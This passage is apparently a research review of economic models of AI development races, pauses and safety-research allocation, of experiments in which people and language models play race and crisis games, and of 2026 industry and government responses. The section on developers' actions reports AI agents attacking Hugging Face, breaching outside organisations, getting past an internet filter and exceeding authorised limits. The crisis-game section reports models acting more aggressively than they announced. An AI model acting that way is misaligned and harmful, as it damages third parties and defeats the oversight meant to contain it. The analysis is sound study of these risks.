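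In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. For many settings, Bostrom himself recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

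Another reason to slow down is to find out how dangerous a technology is. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, where researchers study a technology while few people use it, from learning by doing, where wider use reveals its effects.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study learning by waiting and find that adoption should be gradual. A small example shows why gradual adoption makes sense when harm is irreversible. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If it is, it brings no benefit and does permanent damage of 360 in every industry that adopts it, and researchers have a 50 percent chance each year of discovering that it is harmful.

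An industry that waits a year avoids the damage in 5 percent of cases, which is worth 18, but loses a year's benefit in the 90 percent of cases where the technology is safe. So it should adopt at once only if the yearly benefit is above 20. After a year without bad news, the threshold falls to 10, and after another year to 5, so the technology spreads first to the industries that gain the most from it.

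Joshua Gans (2025) considers the case where adoption itself reveals the harm, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption. If people can learn about the harm only by using the technology, waiting a year means losing a year of benefits without learning anything. A trial in one industry would be better, because although it puts that industry at risk, the result could protect all the others.

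This argument supports trying out AI systems whose failures are limited, but it is weak for a system that could escape human control during the trial, since the first bad result might be catastrophic. Small trials can also miss dangers that appear only at large scale.

### An adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it can't scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm to others or gain too much from success.

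The proposed solution is a cap on the scale of the technology that changes as the regulator learns. For example, if the regulator would choose to allow a million users this year and, if no harm appears, ten million next year, it makes these numbers the legal limits. An eager company with no private information will go straight to the cap, which is the scale the regulator would have chosen. If the company's own tests reveal a problem, it may stop earlier.

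Stopping earlier can only help, because the company values the benefits at least as much as society does and worries no more about the harm. If it still holds back, it has learned something bad or expects to learn something important soon, and society gains from the same caution. The regulator is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as if it controlled the technology directly with its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how eager it is. Under a tax, an eager company might pay and expand too fast, while a hesitant one might give up a useful product.

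They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive cap is the only one a regulator never has reason to replace later. That matters because a company that expects the rules to change may alter its behaviour now to influence the new ones.

A rule that limits the worst outcome may not give the best average outcome, so a regulator that knew a company well might do better with another rule. The guarantee also depends on the regulator's judgement. If the regulator is too optimistic about the technology, its cap will be too loose, and a company with no better information will follow the cap and take on too much risk. The model also has only one company, so it doesn't address whether rivals would slow down too.

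### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Governments may want to limit danger without falling too far behind another country. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline that keeps any level of capability from arriving more than 12 months late.

Gan models a company that, at full speed, uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its compute doubles every six months. The company starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and, 18 months later, has one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The risk of losing control along the way is 75 percent, with state risk and transition risk contributing equally. About three quarters of the total risk falls in the last three months, when the systems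 are most capable.

The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. Without any safety research, running the final system would by itself create a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, a company that used all its compute for safety research would need 2.9 months per halving, or about 17 months in total. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

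Gan's solution is to build the protection before development resumes. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research, and its systems get no more capable. By then it has four times as much compute as at the start, so it can repeat its original development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, leaving 87.5 percent for safety research. Every advance arrives exactly a year later than it would have.

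This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years.

Cheaper versions are possible if safety research works better. The table compares them, with productivity measured relative to Gan's assumption:

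| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Five-year services lost | Risk if productivity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% to safety | 1 | 4.1% | 8% |

The plan relies on compute that keeps doubling while the company earns nothing from customers, which is hard to believe unless investors or a government pay for the chips. Gan lists as limitations the fixed growth of compute and the assumption that the company obeys the rules. Assuming obedience leaves out how a regulator would enforce the rules on a company that knows more than the regulator does.

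### Early or late

Gan's scenario favours a pause at the beginning, whereas Bostrom often prefers one near the end. In Gan's model, the cumulative hazard that a month of waiting saves is about

mA − w

where m is the protection gained from a month of safety research, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of running the current system for another month. At the start, with the usual 5 percent of compute in safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It becomes negative just before month 16, when the current system is already so dangerous that keeping it for another month does more harm than the research can prevent.

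If the company pauses for a year at the start and moves its capability researchers' compute to safety, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. The start is still the best time to pause even if safety research becomes three times as productive on more capable systems. But if half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless later, the best time moves to month 9, and the risk is then 27 percent instead of 30. Bostrom's late pause makes most sense if researchers can learn little about dangerous systems until they have one.

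Slowing development can increase risk if safety research achieves nothing, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account of state risk implies. In that case, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of compute in Gan's scenario would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because each system stays in use for longer.

A year's pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research were useless, because compute would accumulate during the pause and let the company pass through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that the hazard of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, a pause followed by rapid development could be worse than no pause.

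### Who gives up the compute

Another way to support safety research, besides the pause, is to give it more compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether that compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves development on schedule, while taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better systems.

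Which compute the company should give up depends on whether it can switch its research chips to serving customers once development is finished. If it can, it loses more by finishing late, so the compute should come only from customers now. If the chips don't suit that work, it loses less from a delay, and capability research should contribute too. In the main setting, the compute should come only from customers if they end up with more than 63.5 percent of the total after development.

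Suppose customers give up the equivalent of about two months of average service over the 18-month period, and the company spends most of the extra safety compute early. Without any delay to development, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research.

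Gan notes that this early timing is the opposite of the best timing in growth models, where planners spend more on safety later, when people are richer. In Gan's scenario, the danger ends with the development period, so earlier research protects against more of it. Customers also lose less by giving up systems early, while those systems are still fairly weak.

### How much risk a month of safety research removes

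Both of Gan's papers are preprints. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and says he checked all the output. The 18 months and the 75 percent are the AI Futures Project's judgements, as in his model of racing developers, and so is the year of permitted delay. Replacing the 75 percent with the 5 or 10 percent that AI researchers gave in surveys doesn't change how productive safety research has to be, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

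The estimate for the productivity of safety research has even less support. Gan assumes that a month of safety research, at the usual share of compute, removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this figure, which Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of safety assessments could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to give the same result.

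The next table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping the risk at full speed at 75 percent:

| Later hazard removed by a month of research | Risk with the 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| 0% | 76% |
| 4.2% | 57% |
| 8.3% | 40% |
| 15.8% | 17% |

The other models depend on a similar number. Bostrom's depends on how fast the launch risk falls, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's depends on how much giving up consumption improves safety. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can set its cap without this number if waiting only reveals the danger, but needs it if researchers can also reduce the danger in the meantime.

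Gan cites Dario Amodei's view that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. Even if Amodei is right, it would still be unclear how much risk their work removes. Developers can measure how often a system misbehaves in tests and how much a month's work lowers that rate, but nobody can yet check whether halving the failures in tests halves the chance of a catastrophe.

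## Experiments with people and language models in race games

In equilibrium models, each player works out its best reply and expects its rivals to do the same. A real developer might instead copy a rival without calculating anything, or misjudge how the rival will respond to a pause. Researchers have therefore begun to observe how people and language models play small race games.

### A race with a hidden end

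The main game comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and *Humans Are More Diverse* uses the same game to test language models. In every round, the two players choose at the same moment between safe development, which moves their company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moves it one and a half. Each round also pays the player some points:

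| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From round five on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, and if the two companies tie, each gets 50. A company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development.

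In a race that lasts nine rounds, the average length, these rules give a player the following expected points:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against an always-safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if both always choose safe development. But one unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival that never makes one, and it adds little risk. The rival can catch up by also making an unsafe choice, unless the race ends first. If the players knew which round was the last, each would be tempted to choose unsafe development in that round, because the rival could no longer respond.

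### How people played

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60, and 56.4 percent when it was 90. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60. Nor did they support the prediction that people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played.

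Even the drop from 64 to 56 percent is hard to interpret. The researchers added the 10 percent condition later and ran the three conditions on different dates. South Africans made up 69 percent of the group that faced the lowest risk, but 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups. The drop may therefore partly reflect differences in who took part.

The other findings come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For a player who was level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival chose unsafe development as after the rival chose safe. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure falls to 1.3 and is no longer statistically significant at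 the usual level.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is even weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often after rounds in which both players had been safe, but this result is barely statistically significant. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe development again.

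The experiment shows that a large private risk may not be enough to make people careful in a race, but it is much weaker evidence about AI companies. The 100-point prize was worth £2, and each participant decided alone within two minutes. A company's board has months to decide, can take expert advice, answers to investors and could lose the whole business. These differences might make a board more careful than the participants, or more afraid of losing to a rival.

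### Strategies that spread by imitation

In evolutionary game theory, players copy successful strategies instead of calculating their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* includes a simulation with four strategies. One always chooses the safe move, and another always chooses the unsafe move. The other two copy the rival's last choice, one starting with a safe move and the other with an unsafe one.

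From time to time, a simulated player compares its payoff with someone else's. If the other player's strategy earns D points more, the first player adopts it with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βD))

where β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

When β is 2, a strategy with even a small advantage spreads quickly. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that simulated players then choose unsafe development 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent of the time when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. People's rate of unsafe choices did not drop this sharply between 60 and 90 percent. The simulation fits their choices best when β is only 0.01. At that value, a strategy that earns 30 points more has a 57 percent chance of being copied, which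 is little better than chance, so the fit is weak evidence that people learned in this way.

The prediction of almost perfect safety at a maximum risk of 90 percent also depends on allowing only four strategies. Against a rival that opens safely and then copies its opponent, a player who makes a single unsafe choice in round five has a 20 percent chance of winning before the rival can respond. Even at that risk, the unsafe choice raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 61, so a population that could discover this strategy might not stay safe.

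The Anh Han, who co-wrote the experimental study, has also used imitation models to study regulation. In a 2022 paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han and three colleagues argue that punishing all risk-taking can hold back useful development. They propose letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety pledge, and punishing only those that break it.

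The experiment's game differs from the one in their paper, but it shows how a pledge could work. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a ban on unsafe development would lower each player's payoff from 61 to 59 and slow progress by a third. At 60 percent, it would raise the payoff from 27 to 59. A regulator that doesn't know the risk can't tell whether a ban would help. Players who know the risk would sign a pledge at 60 percent but not at 10. In a nine-round race at 60 percent, the fine for breaking the pledge would have to exceed 44 points, because one unsafe choice against a safe rival earns 103 instead of 59.

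Players consider only their own payoffs when deciding whether to sign a pledge. If unsafe development also harmed outsiders, players might refuse a pledge that society needed. Voluntary pledges are therefore better suited to preventing accidents that mostly hurt the developer than to preventing a catastrophe.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares seven language models with the human participants. In the first five rounds of the two-player game, people made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time on average, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The next table gives rates over the whole race for five of the models, each based on 20 players per risk level. The human figures leave out the first round.

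| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5.4-nano's averages in this table are close to people's, but its behaviour was different. The researchers sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, whereas about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. Claude Opus 5 produced only two. It was nearly always unsafe at the lowest risk and nearly always safe at the highest. This strategy is best for two players that make the same choices, though a safe player could still lose to a rival that made one unsafe choice.

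A simulation that replaced people with copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety among people. This matters in a race because one reckless competitor can change what everyone else does.

The researchers also ran 180 races with three to five players, using only the two GPT models and no people. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 16 percent of decisions with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so in 84 to 87 percent. These figures don't isolate the effect of extra rivals, because the payoffs also change with the number of players. If everyone develops safely, each player earns a third of a point per round with three players but loses a fifth of a point with five.

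Some models may not understand the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When the researchers told it the consequences of each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent. None of the seven models in the main comparison took the full test, so it remains uncertain how well they understood the game.

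The wording of a prompt can affect a language model's choices more than the risk itself does. Models made unsafe choices 50 to 98 percentage points more often when the researchers told them to act as risk-takers rather than as very cautious executives. People's measured risk attitudes had almost no relation to how they played. The comparison is uneven because telling a model to take risks partly tells it what to choose.

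This sensitivity gives researchers many ways to find a striking result by chance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can easily try many combinations of prompt, model and settings, then report only the most interesting results. It recommends publishing plans in advance. The findings in *Humans Are More Diverse* are exploratory, so they are better treated as ideas to test than as evidence of stable traits in each model.

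### Classic games in realistic settings

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) test models on a much wider range of dilemmas. They started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1 classified 604 as involving several parties whose choices affect one another, and matched each to one or more of six classic games. It then wrote a scenario for each match and discarded weak scenarios, which left 1,535. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice.

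Each of 15 models advised both sides of every scenario without knowing what the other side would do. The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61 percent of the time. This rate averaged 47 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, 57 percent in the stag hunt, or assurance game, and 77 percent in chicken. It also varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached that outcome 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 percent of the time.

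Five of the 15 models cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, the opposite of what equilibrium theory would suggest. GPT-5.2, for example, reached the best joint outcome in 59 percent of prisoner's dilemmas but only 31 percent of stag hunts. So turning an AI race into an assurance game like the stag hunt might not be enough to make these models recommend a pause.

A higher score doesn't always mean better advice. A minister who limits weapons while the rival builds them ends up with the worst outcome. In the main test, models played only against copies of themselves, so cooperative ones rarely ended up in this position. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores dropped by 6 percentage points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. The scores also count only the two parties' payoffs, so two companies could score well by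 cooperating in a way that harms the public.

Presentation affected the results here too. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers removed the story and left only the numbers, models chose the selfish equilibrium in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. A government that consulted such a model might get different advice depending on whether it described a crisis in words or in a payoff table.

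Cobben and colleagues then added institutions to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, the largest gain. But the institutions were only extra paragraphs in the prompt, and models trained to follow instructions may have just done what the mediator recommended.

Promises sometimes made matters worse. In the game of chicken, the share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6 to 26 percent when the players could exchange messages, and to 38 percent when they could sign contracts. Models that predicted the other side would give way often did not give way themselves. Promises of restraint in an AI race can fail in the same way if each side treats the other's promise as a chance to get ahead.

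### Promises and bluffs in a simulated crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced what it would do and separately chose what it did. The two matched about 70 percent of the time overall.

When the stakes were low, 84 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's moves matched what it had announced. Once the crisis turned nuclear, most of its moves were more aggressive than announced. Its record in a mild crisis therefore gave rivals little basis for predicting its conduct in a serious one. Developers who want to build trust through small agreements face a similar problem, because a company that keeps a minor promise may still break one if keeping it could mean losing the race.

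Deadlines also changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. In one of these, it showed restraint for most of the game and then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. Payne interprets this as exploiting a reputation for restraint. The evidence for a deliberate bluff is limited, because GPT-5.2 was also restrained in games without a deadline, and its final announcement matched the attack it chose. The approaching deadline alone might have changed its behaviour.

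The deadlines came with different crisis stories, so the games can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Announcements were also free and non-binding, unlike the deposits and inspections that states might use to make a promise credible. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, though real governments sometimes make them. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

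## What developers, markets and governments have done

By October 2026, AI developers had raced, paused and made promises in public, so we can compare the economic models' predictions with what developers did. But there are only a few cases, and several models often fit the same case.

### How long a lead lasts

Tan's model of pre-emption assumes that the winner's prize lasts. If this is already true of the industry, leads should persist and firms that fall behind should drop out. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms earn profits continuously, so such a firm should be able to stay in business and catch up.

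Epoch AI tracks which language model scores highest on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the lead. They had held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none had held it for 100 days.

This count makes leads look shorter than they are, because companies often overtake their own models. Grouping Epoch AI's dates and scores by company gives longer periods:

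| Company with the top model | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 6 months |
| Google | March to April 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 7 months |
| Google | November to December 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | December 2025 to at least June 2026 | at least 6 months |

However, the ranking can change between editions of the scores. In a slightly earlier edition, Google also leads for two weeks in early 2026. Rivals can also close a gap quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it scored 5 points more than Anthropic's best released model. That lead was worth about four months of progress, since Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Less than seven weeks after the release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was only 0.3 points behind.

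Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also follow the frontier closely. Epoch AI estimates that their lag averaged four months in the first five months of 2026, counting an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag, since the frontier takes about seven months to rise that far. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, so the true gap may be larger.

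The Harvard economist Jason Furman argues in the Harvard Gazette article *Who’ll win AI race?* that the race has no finish line. A social network could dominate because people had to join the one their friends used, but a ChatGPT user loses nothing if a friend prefers Claude. Furman also thinks most customers will eventually need much less than the best model. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best system may not work at all.

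So the commercial race looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's market than Tan's contest. The evidence is weaker for a race between states, because Furman's exception covers the uses they would compete over. The index also leaves out systems that companies do not release. If AI takes over most AI research, a lead of a few months could become harder to close than any so far.

### Pauses after accidents and pauses that depend on rivals

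In most of the race models, a developer with close rivals won't slow down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may pause briefly, and firms may pace each other when racing is dangerous enough. Any developer may also stop work if its own systems are causing damage it will have to pay for.

Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits the first prediction. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The best models that Anthropic and OpenAI released that month were 0.3 points apart on Epoch AI's scores, so the new pledge would not have required Anthropic to pause unless an unreleased system gave it a larger lead. A leader in Armstrong and colleagues' contest also takes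 little care when its lead is small.

Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work within months. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it says it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

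In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered the training and use of its most capable models with tools. Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

| Action in 2026 | Main reason | Depends on rivals? |
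|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weakens its pledge | Fear of slowing down | Yes |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Attack on Hugging Face | No |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Breaches during tests | No |
| OpenAI's September pause | Agents escaping controls | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | No |
| Amodei proposes a common pace | Danger of faster progress | Mostly |

The pauses show that racing companies can stop for a while, but they are little evidence of whether a company would slow down to prevent a shared catastrophe. A company whose agents attack strangers has selfish reasons to fix the problem, because it can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. A company also loses little ground in a short pause. At the recent rate of progress, the frontier moves only about half a point in two weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its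 two pauses.

OpenAI's rivals didn't stop when it did, either. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but it must have done most of the work earlier, so the launch doesn't show how Anthropic responded to OpenAI's pause. A developer that slowed down without an incident prompting it, or kept its pause after a rival overtook it, would be better evidence of restraint.

Most of what outsiders know about these pauses comes from the companies themselves, and the accounts sometimes differ. Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced the September pause to an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

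### What rivals promised

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared on 12 September. As the policy analyst Aditya Sinha explains in a column for The New Indian Express, Amodei proposes three steps:

- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree limits on the rate of progress, with a waiver from antitrust law.
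- The United States would seek agreements with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. Limits on speed still depend on others. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed the essay within 48 hours, but Sinha notes that none of them named a rate and that endorsing it required no sacrifice. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. One large company that keeps racing could undo an agreement among the others.

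A researcher's resignation was a more costly signal. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* recounts how Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Giving up the options is good evidence that he meant it, but it doesn't show what the companies will do.

The executives' support for pacing may reflect sincere concern, a wish for relief from competition or an attempt to hold back smaller rivals. Sinha questions the last explanation because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies rarely capture a government that is punishing them. That weakens the explanation only for Anthropic.

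Embedded evaluators could matter even without a speed limit, because they could tell rivals about a developer's secret progress. But they may not be independent. Sinha compares them with bank examiners, who work for the supervisor rather than the bank. Under Amodei's plan, however, the developer invites the evaluator and keeps a narrow power to redact its findings.

Sinha also sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down while using chip controls to widen its lead over China. In Roussel and colleagues' model, he argues, a laggard stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. He is right about the laggard, but a wider lead also makes it safer for the leader to pause. In the first setting described earlier, if the laggard races while the leader pauses, widening the initial gap from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the laggard's chance of winning from 38 to 8 percent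 and the risk of catastrophe from about 6 to 1 percent. Amodei's proposals to slow down and keep chip controls are therefore consistent, provided that the controls work and don't provoke an attack.

### What governments have offered

Bargaining theory predicts that a promise will hold only if whoever made it would lose more than they gain by breaking it. A government could penalize developers that break their promises, but fear of a rival state could instead lead it to protect its developers from any rule that slows them down.

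American policy in the summer and autumn of 2026 looks closer to the second case. Sinha reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company each telephoned President Trump in August and blocked a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three developers. The models predict such opposition from companies that are behind. Nvidia's opposition also fits because, although it isn't a rival developer, it earns more when developers buy more chips. Musk posted "Dario is right" in public support of pacing after he had helped to block an institution that might have limited him.

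All three companies then signed the White House accord of 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The signatories promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force. The three companies may have signed because it requires less of them than the body they opposed. That is a simpler explanation than a change of mind after the incidents that summer, which is also possible.

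Audits could still change behaviour if customers, investors or courts punished a company for a bad report. On 7 October the accord was eight days old, too early for an audit to have tested this. The test will be whether a company suffers any consequences for going ahead with a profitable release after an auditor objects. If it doesn't, the accord will have provided information without committing companies to act on it.

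A state can take a company to court for ignoring its laws, which nobody can do under the accord. New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Whether this slows a race depends on how the penalties compare with the gains from winning, and no single state can bind developers in China.

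The United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. An incident channel addresses Fearon's first obstacle, private information. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese network by accident, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The channel does not address the second obstacle, commitment, because neither side has put up anything it would forfeit by breaking a promise.

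Furman says that many of the people he met on a visit to China in May were sincerely worried about AI safety. He thinks American claims that China makes a slowdown impossible are partly sincere and partly a convenient excuse. His contacts may not represent the Chinese leadership, though, and an agreement would require more than concern on both sides.

The two countries would also need to check compliance. Sinha recalls that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei's model for limiting how fast AI improves itself is SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped missiles. Countries can count missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a new model may look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. A first agreement is therefore more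 likely to cover chips or large data centres than the pace of improvement.

### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in the future or to be dead, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings.

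In the simplest model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ is impatience, γ is the curvature of utility, g is the growth rate of consumption and δ is the annual hazard of extinction. Suppose ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1. With growth of 2 percent and no hazard, r is 3 percent. With growth of 30 percent, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, it is 31 percent. With ordinary growth and a hazard of 10 percent a year, it is 13 percent.

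Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while growth might raise their value. Even the effect of growth is uncertain, since the higher interest rates that come with it reduce what future profits are worth today.

Evidence that expected growth raises real interest rates comes from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and from inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Much of it is correlational, and some earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues reply that those studies measured expected inflation badly and that the link should appear only over long periods.

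In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He concluded that markets did not strongly expect growth of 30 percent in the next decade or two. In their original forum post, written when long-term rates were lower, Chow and colleagues allowed that markets might instead be badly underestimating how soon advanced AI would arrive.

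A moderate rate doesn't mean that investors rule out transformative AI, though. A 30-year bond is still valuable if nothing dramatic happens, so its price mostly reflects the ordinary future. Suppose investors think there is a probability P that the payment will be worthless to them in 30 years, because they will be either dead or immensely rich. This adds about −ln(1 − P)/30 to the annual rate:

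| Probability of extinction or immense wealth | Added to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 75% | 4.6 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

A rate of 2.75 percent is hard to reconcile with a probability of 75 percent, but a probability of 10 percent would have almost no visible effect on the rate. Many of the arguments for slowing AI still hold at 10 percent.

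Other influences on interest rates can easily hide an effect of this size. Halperin attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and inflation. Borrowing to build data centres also pushes rates up, and an ordinary boom could lead companies to borrow heavily too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if growth brings treatments that nobody can buy today, people might save more to afford them, which would push rates down.

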